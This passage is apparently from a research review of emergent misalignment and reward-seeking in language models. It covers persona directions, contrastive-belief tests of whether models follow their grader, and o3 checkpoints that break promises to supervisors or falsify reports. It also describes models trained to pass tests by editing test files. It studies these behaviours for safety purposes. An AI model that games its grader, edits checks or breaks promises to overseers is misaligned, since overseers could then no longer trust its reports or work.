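Researchers have also produced emergent misalignment in much smaller open models. According to Wang and colleagues, Edward Turner and colleagues (not the Turner who proposed shard theory) got misaligned answers 40% of the time from a model with 14 billion weights, while 99% of its answers were coherent. Edward Turner's group trained models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and recommendations of extreme sports. Emergent misalignment appeared in Qwen, Llama and Gemma models.

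It even appeared when they changed a single weight matrix W in the simplest possible way, by adding the product of two vectors:

Wx becomes Wx + b(a · x)

The change can only add some amount of the vector b, and the vector a determines how much it adds for an input x. So moving activations along one direction at one place in the network is enough to make the model broadly misaligned.

In a companion study, Soligo and colleagues found that models fine-tuned on different datasets had nearly the same misalignment direction in their activations. When they removed one model's direction from other models, those models gave far fewer misaligned answers. This is good evidence of a common mechanism, but it doesn't show that the direction represents a character or existed before fine-tuning. Similar training from the same starting weights could also have created the same new direction each time.

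Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, provide evidence about where the features come from. In four open models, fine-tuning strengthened features for jailbreak personas, sarcasm, deception and manipulation, and weakened ones for safety and for being an assistant. Steering with single features made aligned models misaligned up to 62% of the time and returned misaligned models almost to normal. Vetter and colleagues searched a million web documents for text linked to these features and found many stories about villains and domination. A more convincing test would be to pretrain a model without such stories and see whether training on bad advice still made it misaligned.

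### Finding the character before fine-tuning

These studies began with models that were already misaligned, so the persona account explained a known result. But it also predicts that researchers should be able to find the character in a model before fine-tuning, and that this character should control what happens afterwards.

*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) tests this more directly. The researchers extracted a small set of persona directions before creating any misaligned model, then tested what role these directions play in emergent misalignment. They compared the results with those for random sets of directions of the same size, which matters because removing enough directions of any kind can disrupt a model. Emergent misalignment had already been discovered, but the researchers couldn't choose the directions by looking at what fine-tuning had changed.

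Zhang and colleagues found another sign that the outcome depends on the earlier model. Fine-tuned models are misaligned on some questions and not on others, and the activations a question produced before fine-tuning could predict how aligned the answers would be afterwards. This worked with activations from both the pretrained model and the version already trained as an assistant. The activations could simply reflect the question's topic, so the result doesn't identify a character. But it would be hard to explain if fine-tuning built the bad behavior from nothing.

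*Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) offers a rival account, in which fine-tuning may damage a model's ability to keep its characters distinct, rather than just making a bad one more prominent. The paper proposes fine-tuning on harmful data with an added loss term that preserves how the model answers questionnaires as each character. If the assistant still became malicious while the other characters stayed distinct, the damage wouldn't be necessary for emergent misalignment.

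Emergent misalignment is easy to reverse, which seems to favor the idea that a character has become more prominent. Wang and colleagues took the GPT-4o model trained on insecure code and fine-tuned it on 120 examples of secure code, which cut its misalignment score to 0.1%. Correct health advice worked nearly as well, cutting the score to 0.5%. If fine-tuning had badly damaged the model's characters, so few examples from an unrelated subject probably couldn't have repaired them. However, the model trained on health advice still wrote more insecure code than the one trained on secure code, so some of the original habit remained.

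### Does the model follow the grader?

An older question about reinforcement learning is whether training agents with reward makes them seek reward. Turner doubted that it does. Behavior in training can't settle this. If the grader rewards what users want, a model that tries to help users and one that tries to satisfy the grader will give the same answers.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) separated the two by changing what models believe about their grader. The paper defines reward-seeking as how much a model represents its grader and acts on beliefs about what the grader rewards. OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organization that studies deceptive AI, collaborated on the work.

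The researchers took one model and fine-tuned two copies of it on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and training manuals. For one copy, the documents claimed that OpenAI's grader rewards a compact way of building lists in Python (a list comprehension), while users prefer an ordinary loop. For the other copy, the preferences were reversed. The measure is

gap = R(grader wants f, users want not-f) − R(grader wants not-f, users want f)

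where R is how often the model's code has the feature f. If the model ignores both preferences, the gap is zero. If it follows the grader, the gap is positive.

The researchers used fine-tuning because a model that reads about a grader's preferences in its prompt may infer that it is being tested. In one example, a model treated the stated preference as a trap and sided with OpenAI's leadership. The researchers gave two authorities opposing preferences because models transfer preferences from one authority to another. A model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that EU law favored comprehensions, inferred that the leadership must support EU law, and began using comprehensions.

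They applied the method to four checkpoints (saved copies) from a training run of OpenAI's o3 that was meant to improve its abilities and included no safety training. For each checkpoint, they fine-tuned 36 models, covering three features of coding style and every pairing of four authorities: the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and EU law. Averaged over 14 coding tests, the gap in favor of the grader grew during training. The gaps between the other authorities changed comparatively little, so the later checkpoints hadn't just become more responsive to everything in the documents.

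The result for honesty is more worrying than the results for coding style. In this test, the model has to promise a supervisor that it won't use a certain tool, but it can finish the task only by using it. These are the rates at which it broke the promise:

| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task finished | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
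| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late checkpoint broke its promise about as often before seeing any of the documents as after reading that the grader rewards finishing the task, so by default it seems to have acted as if finishing were what counted. It almost stopped breaking its promise when it believed that the grader rewards honesty, even though the leadership supposedly wanted the opposite. A second test, in which the model could falsify reports, showed a similar pattern.

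### How far the evidence goes

Højmark and colleagues predicted that the gap would grow if reinforcement learning drives reward-seeking, and the gap grew. They published the prediction with the result, and it specified only the direction of the change, but it could have been wrong. They also checked the method on models with known preferences, training one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method identified the right authority for all three. On the other three sets of tasks, the model trained to please users favored the grader slightly over users on average, perhaps because its original version already did.

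A better check used two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, had trained to pass coding tests by editing the test files. This is reward hacking, or getting a high score without doing the intended task. The average gap in favor of the grader was 86 percentage points in the trained gpt-oss-120b, compared with 33 in the original model, and 15 points in the trained Kimi K2.5, compared with 2 in the original. The documents didn't mention editing tests, so the models appear to have learned something broader than how to edit them.

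The evidence for an increase during ordinary reinforcement learning comes from a single run of one model. The increase was clear on short Python tasks and the broken-promise test, but results were mixed on moral dilemmas and longer programming tasks. vigji (*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, December 2026) tried to replicate the increase with Olmo 3, an open model with public checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning, but did not find it.

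This null result counts against the idea that any reinforcement learning on checkable tasks will produce reward-seeking. It is weaker evidence about o3, because the amount and kind of training could matter. Højmark and colleagues also warned that they needed many attempts to get their documents to work, so a null result on a new model could mean either that the model isn't a reward-seeker or that the documents failed to change its beliefs.

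The o3 results don't contradict Turner's recorded prediction either. In the broken-promise test, the late checkpoint believed that finishing the task would be rewarded, so it never had to choose between finishing the task and getting the reward. Nobody measured whether it would tamper with the reward, which Turner's definition also requires. But the results suggest that reinforcement learning can make a model's beliefs about its grader matter more, which is closer to reward-seeking than Turner's original picture of reinforced habits implies.

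### Why varied training might favor reward-seeking

*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) uses an equation from population genetics to try to calculate which behaviors reinforcement learning will strengthen. In the training setup it studies, a model answers each prompt several times, and training strengthens the answers that score above the average for that prompt.

Suppose a behavior appears in a fraction π of the answers and earns g more than the alternatives, measured in standard deviations. The average score is then πg above that of the alternatives, so the behavior is g(1 − π) above average and the alternatives are πg below it. Training adjusts each in proportion to how often it occurs. The behavior gains π × g(1 − π) and the alternatives lose (1 − π) × πg, which are equal amounts. The log odds L of the behavior therefore change at a rate of

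dL/dt ≈ 2κηgπ(1 − π)

where κη is a constant that depends on the training method. A behavior that doesn't affect the score stays as common as it was. One that helps becomes more common, but very slowly if it is rare. At the same advantage, the log odds rise about 25 times faster for a behavior found in half the answers than for one found in 1% of them.

This means that the frequency of reward-seeking before reinforcement learning could matter as much as its advantage. The Beam team measured both quantities for various behaviors related to alignment and found that the two together predicted the changes better. They fitted the constant on one training run and reused it for others, so their results for those other runs were real predictions, although making them required measuring the model's behavior first.

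*Physics of RL* uses a more elaborate toy model to study when reward-seeking should beat habits that are specific to one environment. The main idea is that thinking about the grader may be useful in every environment. Suppose practice in one environment gives a tenth as much benefit in each of the others. With 100 environments, a skill that transfers improves 1 + 99 × 0.1 = 10.9 times as fast as with one, while a habit that doesn't transfer gains nothing from the other environments. In the model, reward-seeking can therefore beat such habits even if it is very rare at first, as long as training is varied enough. The variety required follows roughly a power law in how rare reward-seeking was at first.

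The argument resembles the one Hubinger and colleagues made for search. Its weakness is that it applies to anything useful everywhere. As a reader of the post pointed out, arithmetic also generalizes well and has nothing to do with reward. The model's author simply assumes that reward-seeking gives better results on average and transfers at least as well as the alternatives, and presents the conclusion as an untested hypothesis. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* adds that reward is only one of several goals that would do equally well in training, so even a correct argument of this kind might not single out reward.

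In Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (December 2026), van der Weij, Schindler and colleagues try to replace such assumptions with measurements. Their framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, describes the separate training pressures that make a trait more or less common, and they tested it on several kinds of reinforcement learning. It also predicts that, for a fixed amount of computation, more varied training favors strategies that work across environments, such as seeking reward. The o3 results don't test this prediction, because those checkpoints differ in how long they had trained, not in how varied the training was. Both the framework and the equation in the Beam report describe how often a behavior occurs, whatever mechanism inside the network produces it.

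### Looking for the grader inside the network

Højmark and colleagues measured only behavior, although their definition refers to a representation of the grader. Even the models' written reasoning is an unreliable sign of reward-seeking. On tests designed to provoke reward-seeking, two o3 checkpoints mentioned graders in 30 to 32% of transcripts but took actions aimed at the grader in 39 to 42%.

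Højmark and colleagues summarize the best internal evidence, which comes from reports that Anthropic published with two of its models. In Claude Opus 4.8, a monitor that reads activations found signs that the model was aware of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even where the prompt didn't mention grading and the model never wrote about it. In Claude Fable 5, linear probes could distinguish environments that were easier to exploit from ones that were harder, and this distinction grew during training. Steering against the representation of the grader changed the model's behavior and lowered its reward.

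The steering result goes beyond the probes, but it is ambiguous in the same way as the cheese channels in the maze-solving mouse. A conscientious programmer also thinks about what the tests will check, and would probably do worse after forgetting it. Anthropic may therefore have lowered the reward by weakening a goal of pleasing the grader, or by removing useful information about the task. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, the shorter account by Højmark and colleagues, likewise describes these as results about awareness of graders, not direct measurements of reward-seeking.

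Wang and colleagues found a different internal change in a model trained to cheat on real coding tasks. The model scored 0% on their main test of misalignment, but it had become more deceptive, and its toxic persona feature was more active than before. Training on reward hacking may therefore work at least partly by changing a model's character, rather than by giving it an interest in reward. If so, the effects should depend on how the model understands the cheating, as they did with the insecure code for a security class. Højmark and colleagues cite evidence for this from inoculation prompting, in which the training prompt explicitly permits or requests the bad behavior. This technique partly prevents reward hacking from making models misaligned in other situations, though it can still have unwanted effects.

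Looking inside the models that Højmark and colleagues fine-tuned could distinguish the two accounts. If the late o3 checkpoint has a goal of pleasing its grader, some edit should make it follow users instead without changing its beliefs about what users and the grader each want. If the toxic persona is responsible, suppressing that feature should make the model keep its promise even when it believes the grader rewards breaking it, but should have little effect on whose preference it follows about loops and list comprehensions.
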